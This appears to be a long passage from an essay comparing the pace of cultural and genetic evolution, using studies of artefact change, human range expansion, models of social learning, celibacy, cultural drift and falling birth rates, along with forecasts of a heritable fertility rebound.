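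The team tracked traits such as loud guitars, engine power and how much of a novel is about grief, and compared their rates of change with those of Darwin's finches, two moths and a snail. The cultural traits changed at about the same pace as the animals. Biologists had studied these animals for decades hoping to see evolution happen, so they are probably among the faster-evolving animals in nature.

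Cosmos' *Modern culture isn't evolving that quickly* explains that the researchers measured change in haldanes because the unit accounts for variation within a population. They think people's preference for the familiar holds many cultural traits near a steady average. When the charts have had little guitar rock for a while, it sounds fresh again, musicians imitate it, and listeners then tire of it. Traits can change a lot from year to year, but their average may hardly move over fifty years.

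Perreault objected in Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020) that the animals have generations of about a year. He thought the useful question was how fast moths and snails would evolve if they lived as long as people. Leroi agreed that even the slowest of his cultural objects change faster than human biology. But he defended the comparison, saying that songs also have short generations, since a new song takes roughly a year to inspire others.

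The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a generation. If a generation lasts one year for songs and 29 years for people, songs go through 29 generations for every human one. A song trait and a human trait that change at the same rate per generation, measured in haldanes, would then differ 29-fold in their rate per year, which is not far from the 35 to 42 implied by Perreault's artefacts. Over a long period, the true gap would be smaller wherever fashions reverse and larger for computers and phones. Leroi's team had no suitable data on these devices, but he expects that they change very fast compared with living things.

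### How fast people filled the planet

The figure of 300 comes from *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion* (Perreault, 2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and covered by Scientific American in *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain*. The paper compares how long humans and other mammals take to occupy a given amount of land, rather than how fast any trait changes.

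Arizona State University's *How humans took over the planet* (2026) describes how Perreault estimated what a typical group of mammals would need to cover the 51 million square miles that humans inhabit. He combined range maps for nearly 6,000 species of land mammal into genera, families and orders, then modelled how the size of a group's range relates to its age, its number of species and the variation in its members' body mass. Older and more varied groups generally cover more land. He estimated that a typical group would need about 88 million years and, according to Scientific American, some 2,200 species. *Homo sapiens* did it as one species in about 300,000 years, which is about 293 times as fast.

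That ratio depends heavily on the starting date. According to the World Socialist Web Site's *How humans’ capacity for cultural adaptation allowed them to spread* (2026), modern humans had spread into many kinds of African habitat by 70,000 years ago and had reached Australia by 50,000 years ago. The ratio would be over 1,200 if we counted from 70,000 years ago, but about 40 if we counted from the first members of the genus *Homo*, who also made tools and lived more than two million years ago.

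The method also can't show that culture was responsible. Perreault assumes, in a passage the same article quotes, that culture works on faster timescales than genetic inheritance. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Exeter, told Scientific American that culture was probably a key to human success, but that cooperation, language, individual intelligence or some mixture of these might be the cause. He still welcomed the attempt to quantify what had been "just a vague claim".

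### Why the figures differ so much

Estimates based on knowledge give much larger numbers. A passage reproduced in Carrigan (2013) credits Eric Beinhocker with the estimate that the world's specialised knowledge is perhaps a billion times the technological variation in a prehistoric band of hunter-gatherers. This is a ratio between two amounts, so it has to be divided by time before it can be compared with the ratios between speeds. If the growth took 12,000 years, the rate is about 1,700 darwins. Whether that is faster than the evolution of animal bodies depends on the period over which the animal rate is measured. It is roughly an eighth of the rate Perreault found for animal bodies over a single year, but his line for animal bodies gives only about 8 darwins over 12,000 years, which would make knowledge some 200 times as fast.

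| What the comparison counts | Culture relative to genes |
|---|---|
| Songs, novels, cars and articles against wild animals, each in its own generations | about 1 |
| Size of artefacts against animal bodies, over 1 year | 1.5 |
| The same, over 1,000 years | 5.7 |
| The same, per generation | about 35 to 42 |
| Time taken to occupy the human range | about 300 |
| Specialised knowledge, over 12,000 years | about 200, from a very rough estimate |

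These quantities can change at different rates. A spear point can only vary so much in length before it stops working, so artefact sizes change slowly even when people invent new weapons. Range can grow quickly through a few inventions, such as warm clothing and boats. Knowledge can accumulate in libraries and across many people without any individual knowing more than a forager did. For example, according to the passage in Carrigan, hardly anyone in rich countries knows how to produce food.

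The number of options open to a person is a separate measure. A shopper can choose among thousands of foods without knowing how they are made, and can eat only a few. This number is closer to what the speed argument describes, since drives act on the things available to a person. But the studies above do not measure it, and a simple count would mislead if it gave each of a hundred soft drink brands the same weight as the contraceptive pill.

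*Cultural Evolution as a Non-Stationary Stochastic Process* (2016) argues that calendar time suits biology, where mutations arrive at a roughly constant rate, but not culture, where growing populations and better communication multiply the exchanges between people. Measured per exchange, modern culture would appear to change much more slowly. That measure is reasonable for studying how inventive people are, but using it doesn't speed up natural selection, which still takes generations however many people are inventing things.

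### The rate that the argument about drives needs

Nobody appears to have measured *k* for hunger, lust or the wish for status. Pagel and colleagues remark that the best values of traits are "seldom known" even for wild animals, and that a population can change steadily and seem to keep up while falling further behind. In *Evolution of cultural traits occurs at similar relative rates*, Currie and Mace (2014) estimated how fast features of social organisation changed in sub-Saharan Africa and in island southeast Asia and the Pacific, but they compared those features with one another, not with genes, so their estimates don't supply *k* either.

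The rates researchers have measured are poor substitutes for *k*. Pottery can change for centuries without affecting what level of hunger best helps people survive and reproduce. A new contraceptive can change the link between sexual desire and having children within a few years. Culture can also keep *k* low, as cheese-making does, and warm clothing may have made unnecessary much of the genetic change that the expansion Perreault measured would otherwise have required.

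To measure *k* directly, researchers would have to record how strongly people feel a drive and how many children they raise over many generations, then track how the strength associated with the most descendants changes. Birth records go back centuries, but they don't show how strong people's desires were.

The argument requires only a modest rate of change. In the earlier example, the best value moved by 0.1 standard deviations per generation and the population ended up four standard deviations behind. That rate is only 2.5 to 5 times what Pagel and colleagues consider sustainable. A small ratio measured this way would therefore support the argument better than a ratio of thousands in a less relevant quantity. The exact rate matters mainly for the 12,000 years since farming began. In that time, selection could have caught up with a single shift in a drive's best strength, but not with a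 shift that continued at 0.1 standard deviations per generation.

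## Why selection favoured culture, and how culture spreads values that cost offspring

Culture changes faster than genes, which is probably one reason humans have it. Selection can build an instinct only if the conditions that reward it last for many generations. Where conditions change sooner, an animal that learns does better, and it may do better still by copying one that has already learned. In the 1970s and 1980s, Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, and then Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, turned these ideas into mathematical models. The models show why selection would favour copying and how copying can spread values that leave people with fewer children.

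### When copying pays

Selection favours copying only when conditions change too fast for genes to keep up, but slowly enough that what the last generation learned is still mostly right. *The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning* (Turner, Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a common finding of earlier models. If conditions change faster than that, copied information is out of date, and individuals do better learning for themselves. The simulations in *A neural network model for the evolution of reconstructive social learning* show the same pattern. In the most stable environments, populations lost the ability to learn altogether. At intermediate levels of stability, many combined individual learning with copying, and in the least stable environments, most came to rely on individual learning alone.

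On this account, culture is useful because of the speed gap, so fast cultural change is not in itself a failure. But copying can help the individual who does it without helping the population. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed this in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988) with an imaginary species he called the snerdwump. Its environment has two possible states, each favouring a different behaviour. In each generation, a disturbance occurs with probability *u*, after which both states are equally likely. Some snerdwumps work out the right behaviour for themselves, which uses up part of the benefit. Others avoid this loss by copying a random member of the previous generation.

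Suppose working out the right behaviour uses up 40% of its benefit, and *u* is 0.1. Individual learners keep 60%. The first copier among them can expect 90%, so copying spreads. But copiers add no new information, and as they multiply, they increasingly copy each other, so what they copy is older and more often wrong. Copying stops spreading when it too yields only 60%, which happens when five sixths of the population copy. By then, a third of the population is doing the wrong thing, and average fitness is the same as before anyone copied.

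Biologists call this result Rogers's paradox, because human culture plainly did help people to multiply. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, in *The cultural evolution of technology*, describe three ways in which culture can raise average fitness. If neighbours are related, people who put effort into learning for themselves also help relatives who carry copies of their genes, so selection keeps more of these learners. People can also learn for themselves when it is easy and copy others when it is not. Finally, improvements can accumulate, since someone who starts with a good bow only has to make it slightly better. To show the value of accumulated knowledge, they cite the British expedition under Sir John Franklin, which spent two winters trapped in the Arctic ice in the 1840s. Everyone died of hunger or scurvy near King William Island, where Inuit have lived for at least 700 years.

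In Rogers's model, if *u* rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the share of copiers eventually falls from 83% to 36%, and average fitness ends up where it was. But selection takes generations to make that adjustment, and until it does, copiers get only 28% of the benefit. The readiness to copy is therefore one more evolved trait that can lag behind a change in conditions. Whether people today copy too much is harder to say, because modern life has both more change and more options, and these had opposite effects in Turner and colleagues' own model. In that model, everyone learns individually and copying only provides a starting point. Frequent change still made copying less common, but more options made it more common, even when the environment changed often.

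### The condition for a costly value to spread

People get values from their parents, from other elders such as teachers and priests, and from peers. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's 1981 book on cultural transmission treats a cultural trait much as geneticists treat a gene variant. In their model, parents pass the trait on with a fixed probability that depends on whether both, one or neither of them has it, and elders or peers may then pass it to children who did not get it at home. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman used falling family size as a leading example of a trait that can spread even though it reduces the number of offspring. As Rogers points out, they did not let genes evolve at the same time, so we can learn little from their results about how much genes constrain culture.

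A simplified version fits in one line. Suppose that people who hold a rare value forgo a share *c* of the children they would otherwise have, that a share *v* of their children keep the value, and that each carrier converts *b* other people per generation. If the rest of the population just replaces itself, the value spreads when

*v*(1 − *c*) + *b* > 1

Suppose a value halves the number of children its carriers have (*c* = 0.5), and 80% of those children keep it (*v* = 0.8). Families then supply 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 new carriers for each old one, so the value spreads only if each carrier also makes more than 0.6 converts on average. With a generation of 29 years, that is about one convert per carrier every 48 years.

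At that slow pace, the loss of offspring determines whether the value spreads. With *b* at 0.6, the number of carriers stays constant, but it would grow by 40% per generation if the value did not lead them to have fewer children. If schools, newspapers and travel raise *b* tenfold, to 6, carriers multiply 6.4-fold in a generation, compared with 6.8-fold without the loss of offspring, so the same loss barely slows the value's spread. Carriers can lose at most all of their children, whereas the number of converts can keep rising with better communication until few people remain to convert.

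In *Cultural niche construction with application to fertility control*, Denton, Kendal and colleagues (2023) derive a condition of the same form for acceptance of contraception. When children learn from elders, *b* equals *h*(1 − *ψ*), where *h* measures how readily people adopt the idea when they encounter it and *ψ* measures how strongly they conform to the majority. Full conformity (*ψ* = 1) reduces *b* to zero, so a rare value can't spread this way.

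The model's condition for a value to spread through peers is stricter. Without conformity it is *v*(1 − *c*)(1 + *h*) > 1, because only children who got the value from their parents can start passing it to peers. In the example, *h* would have to exceed 1.5, but its maximum in the model is 1. However, the model includes only one round of peer contact per generation. With *h* at 0.6, a second round would be enough, since 0.4 × 1.6 × 1.6 is about 1.02. Peers can pass on a value many times before they finish having children, and each round makes the loss of offspring matter less.

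### Small families and prestige

Denton and colleagues' model depends heavily on the assumption that people can take up the idea of contraception from others but never drop it. If 30% of children instead copied a random elder, whatever that elder's values, a value that reduced offspring by 10% would still decline, though more slowly than if children copied only their parents. For each person who holds the value now, the next generation would have 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 people who got it from their parents and 0.3 who got it from elders, a total of 0.93. To reverse the decline, children would have to copy elders who hold the value about 23% more often than other elders.

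Sano and Takezawa (2025) found much the same in simulations of 1,000 individuals. They used the rates of copying from elders that selection had produced in earlier runs. Harmful traits stayed at or below 20% of the population when children had no preference for them. Making a harmful trait 5% more attractive changed little, but making it twice as attractive raised it to 89% in some runs. Access to elders and peers is therefore not enough to spread a value that reduces the number of offspring. The value also needs some advantage in attracting imitators.

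Prestige can supply that advantage. A boy who wants to shoot as far as his uncle does will copy the length of his uncle's bow, its taper and the way the string is plaited, because he can't tell which of them matters. Boyd and colleagues cite laboratory and field evidence that children and adults copy a wide range of traits from successful people. Such copying usually helps and saves the effort of working out why someone succeeds, but it also spreads whatever else successful people happen to do.

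Richerson and Boyd apply this to family size in a passage that the economist Robin Hanson reproduces in *Hail Richerson & Boyd*. Modern economies reward managers and professionals with money and status. People who put off marriage and children to study and work have an advantage in competing for those jobs, and others imitate those who get them. Colleran's (2016) review, *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, gives the example that only one person can become chief executive, while most people can become parents. Teachers may be an even better example, since they spread the value of education to many children and show in their own lives what it requires.

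Ihara and Feldman (2004), in *Cultural niche construction and the evolution of small family size*, turned this into a model with two traits. Children get the first, a preference for education, only from their parents. They get the second, a preference for a small family, from parents or from other elders. The model rests on three further assumptions:

- Couples have fewer children if one partner prefers a small family, and fewer still if both do.
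- The more common the preference for education, the more children learn from elders rather than parents.
- People with fewer children are somewhat more likely to reach positions, such as teaching, from which they influence the young.

As education spreads, it opens the channel through which the preference for small families spreads. According to Denton and colleagues, this preference can spread even if people with few children are only slightly overrepresented among the influential, provided that the use of this channel depends strongly on education.

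Denton and colleagues' own model adds peers and conformity. For a rough calculation, suppose that couples in which both partners accept contraception have 20% fewer children, and that parents pass on the idea without bias. The idea spreads among peers if *h* is above 0.11. Conformity at *ψ* = 0.5 doubles this threshold to 0.22, and universal education that makes people twice as receptive brings it back to 0.11. In the versions where the idea needs education to spread, births start to fall some time after deaths do, because education reduces mortality first.

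Falling death rates may also matter directly. Wodarz, Stipp and colleagues, in *Evolutionary dynamics of culturally transmitted, fertility-reducing traits*, model a crowded population of fast and slow breeders in which the slow breeders attract more imitators. In a crowded population, births can only fill the places that deaths leave, so a lower death rate gives fast breeders fewer chances to pull ahead, while imitation continues as before. Slow breeding can gain a foothold once the death rate falls below

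*d* = *r*f / (1 + (*r*f − *r*s)/*β*)

where *r*f and *r*s are the birth rates of fast and slow breeders without crowding, and *β* measures the flow of converts to slow breeding. With invented rates of 6%, 3% and 2% a year, the threshold is 2.4%, or an average life of about 42 years. Below 1.2%, or 83 years, slow breeders take over completely. The effect disappears if the population simply grows exponentially, though it returns in a version where the limit on population size keeps rising.

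All of these models start with influential people who have fewer children, and Colleran objects that this leaves the origin of the behaviour unexplained. She also points out that people use contraception to space births as well as to limit them, so accepting it does not necessarily mean wanting a small family. Imitation is also hard to distinguish from calculation. If children become more expensive to raise, parents may watch what successful families do as evidence about costs. *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline* reports that behaviour became more uniform within communities, as expected if it spreads socially, but does not rule out individual calculation of costs and benefits.

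### Celibate orders

Monks and nuns are the extreme case, since *c* is 1 and the first term of the condition is zero. An order survives only if each member recruits, on average, at least one successor. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, used this example in a reply to Quintin Pope, who had argued that human evolution tells us nothing about sudden jumps in AI abilities. Mowshowitz said that reproductive fitness constrained culture much better when culture changed slowly, and that in the past cultures that were very bad at reproducing, such as monastic forms of Christianity, limited their own size. This fits the condition, because an order that recruits face to face from nearby villages makes few converts in a generation.

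But celibacy may not have reduced fitness. Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits*, studied Buddhist farmers and herders in western China, where parents sometimes sent a son to the monastery. Men with a monk for a brother had more children, and grandparents with a monk for a son had more grandchildren. They suggest that brothers compete for their parents' wealth, so sending one to the monastery helps the others marry and raise families. If so, the monk has no children of his own, but his celibacy increases his parents' inclusive fitness, and *c* overstates the loss.

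Von Pein and colleagues dispute this in *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*. They object, among other things, that the study counted children in most comparisons but used age at first birth for monks' sisters-in-law. Micheletti and colleagues reply in *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models* (2023) that they used the field data to check whether the conditions their model requires were present, and that people sometimes misunderstand the goals and methods of such studies.

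A broader test has since given the family explanation some support. Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace (2026), in *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices*, compared 352 societies and found celibacy mainly in monogamous ones where people inherit wealth, especially land. Monks were relatively more common where the groom's family paid at marriage, and nuns where the bride's family did. Their model gave a 93% probability that the effect for monks runs in the predicted direction, and 76% for nuns. They did not directly measure competition between siblings. The evidence is only suggestive, but it makes celibacy a doubtful example of culture overriding reproductive fitness. Religious orders may have stayed small partly because families could benefit from giving up only a limited number of sons and daughters.

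### Hanson on cultural drift

Hanson, who teaches at George Mason University, argues that norms also change faster than competition between cultures can weed out harmful ones. This second speed mismatch doesn't involve genes. A culture with harmful norms shrinks, or its neighbours replace it. This works as a correction if there are many separate cultures, failing ones disappear quickly, and neither norms nor conditions change much in the meantime.

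In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson argues that all these conditions held three hundred years ago. The human population doubled about once every thousand years, so circumstances changed slowly. War, famine and pandemics often tested hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures. He thinks every one of these conditions has since got worse, in a passage that *Considerations on Cultural Drift* reproduces. The world economy now doubles in less than 20 years. People admire activists who push for large changes in norms, mostly for reasons unrelated to a culture's survival. Peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones and then into a single dominant elite culture. Because of peace, health and wealth, cultures now hardly ever die.

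He thinks the main pressure left is that some groups have more children than others, which takes centuries to have an effect. A simple calculation supports this. A group that is 1% of the population and doubles in each generation relative to everyone else needs between six and seven generations, or about 190 years, to reach half. If a fifth of its children leave and join the majority, it needs about 12 generations, or 350 years. The Amish and Hutterites are the usual examples of such groups. Richerson and Boyd attribute these groups' large families, despite considerable wealth, to customs that block the ordinary spread of professional values.

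Hanson worries about norms that nobody can easily change alone, not about all of culture. Individuals and firms can try out new technologies and business practices on their own, and he thinks innovation there is faster than ever. In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, he adds that people now inherit norms in a more abstract form. They infer a general value from particular examples, and each person infers something slightly different. He argues that these errors can fail to cancel out, even across millions of people, because people often draw on the same few films, songs and historical events.

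Hanson has clearer evidence that the conditions for correction have weakened than that harmful norms have accumulated. One reader objected that low fertility was the only harmful trend he had identified. Hanson replied that drift generally produces many maladaptations, so we should expect more. That follows from his theory, but it isn't a second example. Another reader thought much of the change he worries about is people abandoning irrational norms once societies no longer need them. His account of the past also needs better evidence, since it depends on how often peasant cultures disappeared because of their norms rather than bad harvests or stronger neighbours.

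Low fertility also may not be bad for a culture in the way it is bad for genes. One hypothesis in Colleran's review is that groups with small families compete better for investment, development and immigrants, so competition between cultures would favour the small-family norm. Immigrants can make up for the lower number of births, at least while other societies still have large families.

Some of Hanson's readers doubt that "drift" is the right word, because the change seems to have a direction. This is partly a dispute about terms, since "drift" can also mean being carried in one direction, but random and directed change should produce different patterns. If norms wandered at random, some societies should have moved towards larger families and others towards smaller ones, unless a shared global culture moved them all the same way. If people instead copy the successful, and success requires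 putting off children, family size should fall wherever schools and professional careers spread.

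## Falling birth rates as a test case

Family size has fallen in rich and poor countries and among people of every major religion. It is usually measured in births per woman, the number of children a woman would have if a single year's birth rates applied throughout her childbearing life. The world average was just under 5 in 1950. Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* gives 5.3 for 1963, 3.3 for 1990 and about 2.2 for 2026. The latest UN estimates, published in 2024, put the average at 2.3. IISD's *Global population to peak this century* reports that the same estimates put more than half of all countries below 2.1, the level at which a population with low child mortality replaces itself. *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States* (Chamie, 2026) reports a record low of 1.6 for that country.

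The UN expects global fertility to stay above replacement level for another two decades, but in August 2026 Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick concluded that it has probably already fallen below that level. According to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026), they put worldwide replacement at about 2.2 children per woman, because more children die in poor countries, and the actual rate is now about the same. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, while the UN expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

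The speed argument depends more on falling birth rates than on any other evidence, because sweet food does little to reduce how many descendants people have.

### Births fell before the pill

In France, births began to fall in the late eighteenth century, about a hundred years before they did in most neighbouring countries. Across the developed world, births per woman dropped by more than half between the 1850s and the early 1900s, according to the Royal Society's *A fertile future?* (2014). These declines began long before the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960. Colleran points out that withdrawal played a critical part in many of them, and still does in some places. She thinks all populations have probably tried to control their births in some way.

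This timing is a problem for the claim that modern technology cut the link between sex and reproduction. *A lot of people want kids*, a companion page to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists "sex without reproduction" among the bargains people accepted as soon as technology offered them. But withdrawal requires no technology, and because it reduces sexual pleasure, couples who practised it must have had a fairly strong reason to avoid another birth. People in eighteenth-century France therefore probably began to want fewer children, or longer gaps between them. Modern methods made those wishes much easier to carry out and may well have hastened later declines, but they can't have started the early ones.

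In the early stages of the decline, the fall in births also overstates the loss of descendants. Suppose a woman in 1800 had five children and two died young, while a woman today has two and both survive. Births have fallen by 60%, but the number of children who grow up has fallen by only a third.

### Do small families pay off later?

Natural selection depends on whether people with small families leave fewer descendants than neighbours with large ones. A birth rate below replacement shows only that the population will eventually shrink. Mace, in *When not to have another baby*, stresses that an animal breeding at the maximum rate would not succeed in the real world, because parents have limited resources to divide among their offspring. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, followed Finnish families through three generations of eighteenth- and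 nineteenth-century church registers and found evidence that the children of women with larger families were less successful.

Some evolutionary researchers think the low fertility of modern families is an evolved response that still helps people leave descendants in the long run. In their view, parents who have two children and spend heavily on each give them a lasting advantage in wealth and status. The family then either has more descendants in later generations or survives a crisis that wipes out poorer families.

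The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan agrees that the response evolved but doubts that it still works. *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) argues that humans have long depended on difficult skills, so selection favoured parents who adjusted their investment in children to what those skills would earn. Modern labour markets reward schooling far more than foraging did, and almost all children now survive. Parents with the old psychology therefore keep investing in each child well past the point where it brings them more grandchildren.

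Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and colleagues tested the optimistic view on 7,107 men who lived in Albuquerque, New Mexico, between 1990 and 1993. If smaller families lead to more descendants, men with a moderate number of children should have the most grandchildren. Instead, the number of grandchildren rose almost in a straight line with the number of children, according to Collins and Page's *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (2018). Children from large families did get less education and lower incomes. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues admit that their American analyses are not definitive tests of the theory, because they ran some before forming the hypotheses.

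Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, covered both sexes and more generations. They began with 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and traced all their registered descendants up to the end of 2009. To estimate each person's fitness, they multiplied the number of further children each living descendant could expect to have by that descendant's genetic relatedness to the original person (a half for a child, a quarter for a grandchild and so on). A young grandchild who can expect 1.8 children adds 0.45 to the estimate.

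Growing up in a small family helped people at school and at work. Compared with people from families of one or two children, those from families of seven or more had school marks 0.33 standard deviations lower and incomes 0.21 standard deviations lower, after adjustment for their parents' social position and other early circumstances. The benefit was greatest when the parents were well off. It reached later generations but faded. The parents' family size explained 2.0% of the variation in education among the people first studied and 0.3% among their grandchildren.

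This advantage never led to more descendants. A person's estimated fitness rose linearly with their number of children (correlation 0.84), without levelling off even for the largest families. The average was 1.7 children, so most people had far fewer than the number that would have maximised their fitness.

Goodman and colleagues could not assign family sizes at random, so couples with more money or better health may have had more children and also been better able to raise them. That would make large families look more advantageous than they would be for other couples. But the straight line appeared among people of both high and low social origin, so wealth is unlikely to account for all of it. The estimate also leaves out help given to relatives, so an aunt who pays for her nephew's upbringing gets no credit for his children. Sweden's welfare state may also reduce the disadvantages of growing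 up in a large family.

Four generations of data also can't rule out a benefit that appears only in a rare catastrophe. But Colleran reports that researchers who modelled such crises found it extremely difficult to create conditions in which late-breeding families with few children outlasted the others. On present evidence, having few children generally reduces people's fitness in modern societies, and the view that it raises fitness in the long run has little support beyond theory.

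### Four explanations

Why do people have so few children, then? The table compares four common answers.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The desire for sex no longer leads to births | Births fall when effective contraception arrives | Large declines came before modern methods |
| Children have become more expensive to raise well | Births fall as schooling pays more, and children from small families do better | The Swedish data fit, at least for education and income |
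| People give up children to compete for status | Ambitious people have children later, and fewer of them | Births came later in high-status Swedish families, but the totals were not consistently lower |
| People copy small families from others | Births fall along lines of social contact, even where costs have changed little | Declines often spread between groups that share a language or religion |

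According to *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries*, richer people have more children in many subsistence societies, but in market economies the relationship is often absent or reversed. This is puzzling because richer people would have more children if money were the only limit. Liu and Lummaa (2013) credit Daniel Vining with bringing the puzzle to evolutionary biologists' attention in 1986. The cost explanation can account for it, because rich parents spend more on each child and lose more income when they take time off work. The status explanation can account for it too, so a negative link between wealth and births isn't evidence for one over the other.

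Childlessness might help distinguish status competition from investment in each child as a cause of falling birth rates. A parent who wants to give each child the best start still needs at least one child, whereas someone competing for a top position may do best with none. In Goodman and colleagues' data, about a quarter of the original group left no children, including those who died young. But childlessness was most common among men from poorer families, which looks more like trouble finding a partner than a sacrifice for a career. People from high-status families had their first child later than those from low-status families, at age 27.2 compared with 25.8, but in the first generation they still had more children overall, especially the men. This is weak support for status competition as the main cause, at least in Sweden at that time.

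To separate the effects of costs and copying, researchers need places where one changed without the other. Colleran describes a model by Elhanan Borenstein and colleagues in which several groups are in contact. People in a less educated group start to limit the size of their families sooner than they would in isolation, because they meet people from a group that already does. This would explain why birth rates tend to fall first among educated people and then among their neighbours, at lower and lower levels of development. If only costs mattered, each group's birth rate should not fall until its own economy had changed.

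Recent worldwide figures seem to support copying as the explanation. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found birth rates trending downward in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of lasting stability in any of them, according to the Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻, 2026). Birth rates are now also falling among poor and less educated people, whose higher rates demographers had expected to offset low ones elsewhere. But cities, schools and better child survival have also spread worldwide, and each could change what parents gain from another child.

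In another version of the social explanation, Lesley Newson and colleagues suggest that people get more encouragement to have children from relatives than from friends and coworkers, so births fall when people move away and relatives make up less of their social circle. Colleran replies that the influence of relatives on births varies widely from place to place.

She also explains why the data have settled so little. A school, for example, makes children more expensive and introduces them to new people at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. She proposes asking separately what starts a decline, what spreads it and what keeps births low. This seems sensible, since the French case shows that a decline can start without modern contraception, which could still play a large part in keeping births low.

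Only the first explanation in the table fits the simple picture of an unchanged desire for sex in a world with new technology. The second and third involve other old drives, to provide for children and to gain status, in a new kind of economy. In the fourth, people's learned values change.

### How fast selection could raise family size

Selection has had only a few generations to respond. But selection on family size is unusually strong, because the number of children a person has is very nearly the same thing as fitness.

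The breeder's equation needs the average family size of parents, counting each parent once per child. A family of four then counts four times, and a childless person doesn't count at all. This average exceeds the ordinary one by the variance divided by the mean:

*S* = variance / mean

Suppose people have 1.6 children on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3 and a heritability of 0.2. Dividing the variance (1.3², or 1.69) by the mean gives an *S* of about 1.06. Multiplying *S* by the heritability gives a rise of about 0.21 children per generation. At that rate, the average would climb from 1.6 to 2.1 in about two and a half generations, or 70 years.

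This is an illustration, not a forecast. It holds constant the heritability and spread of family sizes, contraception, the cost of children and the norms people learn, and assumes that the same gene variants favour large families in every generation. The chosen spread, at least, is realistic. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* reports a standard deviation of 1.36 in a group of Chilean women, who averaged 2.67 children.

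A rise of 0.21 children is 0.16 standard deviations, roughly 50 times the change per generation in the strongest polygenic trends from ancient DNA. It also exceeds Kopp and Matuszewski's rule of thumb for the fastest genetic change a population can sustain, though a population might change that fast for a few generations. So selection is not necessarily too slow to matter for family size within a century.

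The heritability of fertility is the most doubtful input. Collins and Page give a usual range of 0.2 to 0.4 for modern populations. In 1930 Ronald Fisher, a founder of population genetics, estimated 0.4 from data in which a woman had 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had, and 0.11 more for each extra child her grandmother had. Studies of Danish twins found a heritability close to zero before Denmark's birth rate fell, and as high as 0.4 to 0.5 while it was falling.

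Rapid cultural change can make genes matter more to how many children people have. Over a long period, selection tends to use up the genetic variation in a trait so closely tied to fitness, leaving little for children to inherit, but new conditions can make other differences count. A woman who wanted three children and a woman who wanted eight might once have had about the same number. When couples can choose, the size of their families depends more on what they want. Collins and Page cite American heritability estimates of 0.24 to 0.76 for the desires, ideals and expectations people have about children.

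Selection may therefore now favour a stronger wish for children, which mattered less when sex led to children whether or not people wanted them. It may also act on other traits that affect family size, including personality and the age at which people start a family. Goodman and colleagues note that selection for an earlier first birth is one of the most consistent findings about modern populations. They also cite a study of American women that found selection for shorter height, lower cholesterol and lower blood pressure. These findings do not show how much the genes have already changed.

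### Models of a rebound

If people with large families pass on whatever made them have large families, birth rates should eventually rise. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014) simulated this in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, using one lifestyle with many children and one with few. Each simulated person inherits a preference from their parents, but can follow it only if at least one of their role models lives that way. At the start, 80% prefer a small family but have no role model with one.

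When the low-fertility lifestyle appears, it spreads quickly and births fall. People who still prefer large families then have more children, who inherit the preference. Over the simulation's 25 generations, or about 700 years, the high-fertility lifestyle takes over and births recover.

In a second version, several preferences affect family size, people's preferences can differ from their parents', and new lifestyles keep appearing. Births then recover only partly. Kolk and colleagues conclude that today's low fertility can last if culture keeps producing new lifestyles that involve fewer children. This is close to the moving-target model, because each new lifestyle shifts the target before the population has adjusted to the last one. The preferences could be genetic or learned at home, so this kind of rebound doesn't depend on genes.

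The UN's method assumes that once a country's birth rate has finished declining, it fluctuates around a long-term average. To forecast birth rates for specific dates, Collins and Page replaced this assumption with the breeder's equation, at a heritability of 0.3. They also assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. *S* is then always one child, so births rise by 0.3 per generation, or 0.05 every five years.

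Their results for the end of the century differ considerably from those of the UN method:

| Births per woman, 2095–2100 | UN method | With heritable family size |
|---|---|---|
| World | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North America | 1.85 | 2.67 |

In the forecast, the world population in 2100 is 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion. This assumes that no further shock or new lifestyle pushes births down. Collins and Page accept that one might, but suggest that its effect could be small. The people whose share of the population is growing are those who had large families despite contraception, careers and low child mortality. More of the same influences should therefore not deter their children, and only a new kind of change could keep births low.

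### Genes that matter in one generation and not the next

Both forecasts can fail if children don't keep what made their parents' families large. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France, after adjusting for social and economic differences, the link between a woman's family size and her parents' was half as strong for the generation born in the 1960s as for the one born in the late 1920s. But most studies of other developed countries had found that the link was stable or growing stronger.

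Genetic data suggest a further problem. Felix Tropf and colleagues (2016) analysed the DNA of 31,396 unrelated people from six Western countries. When they treated everyone as one population, common gene variants explained about 4% of the differences in number of children. Among people from the same country and period (before or after the twentieth-century fall in births), the variants explained about 22%. The researchers found no evidence that the variants had the same effects in different countries or periods.

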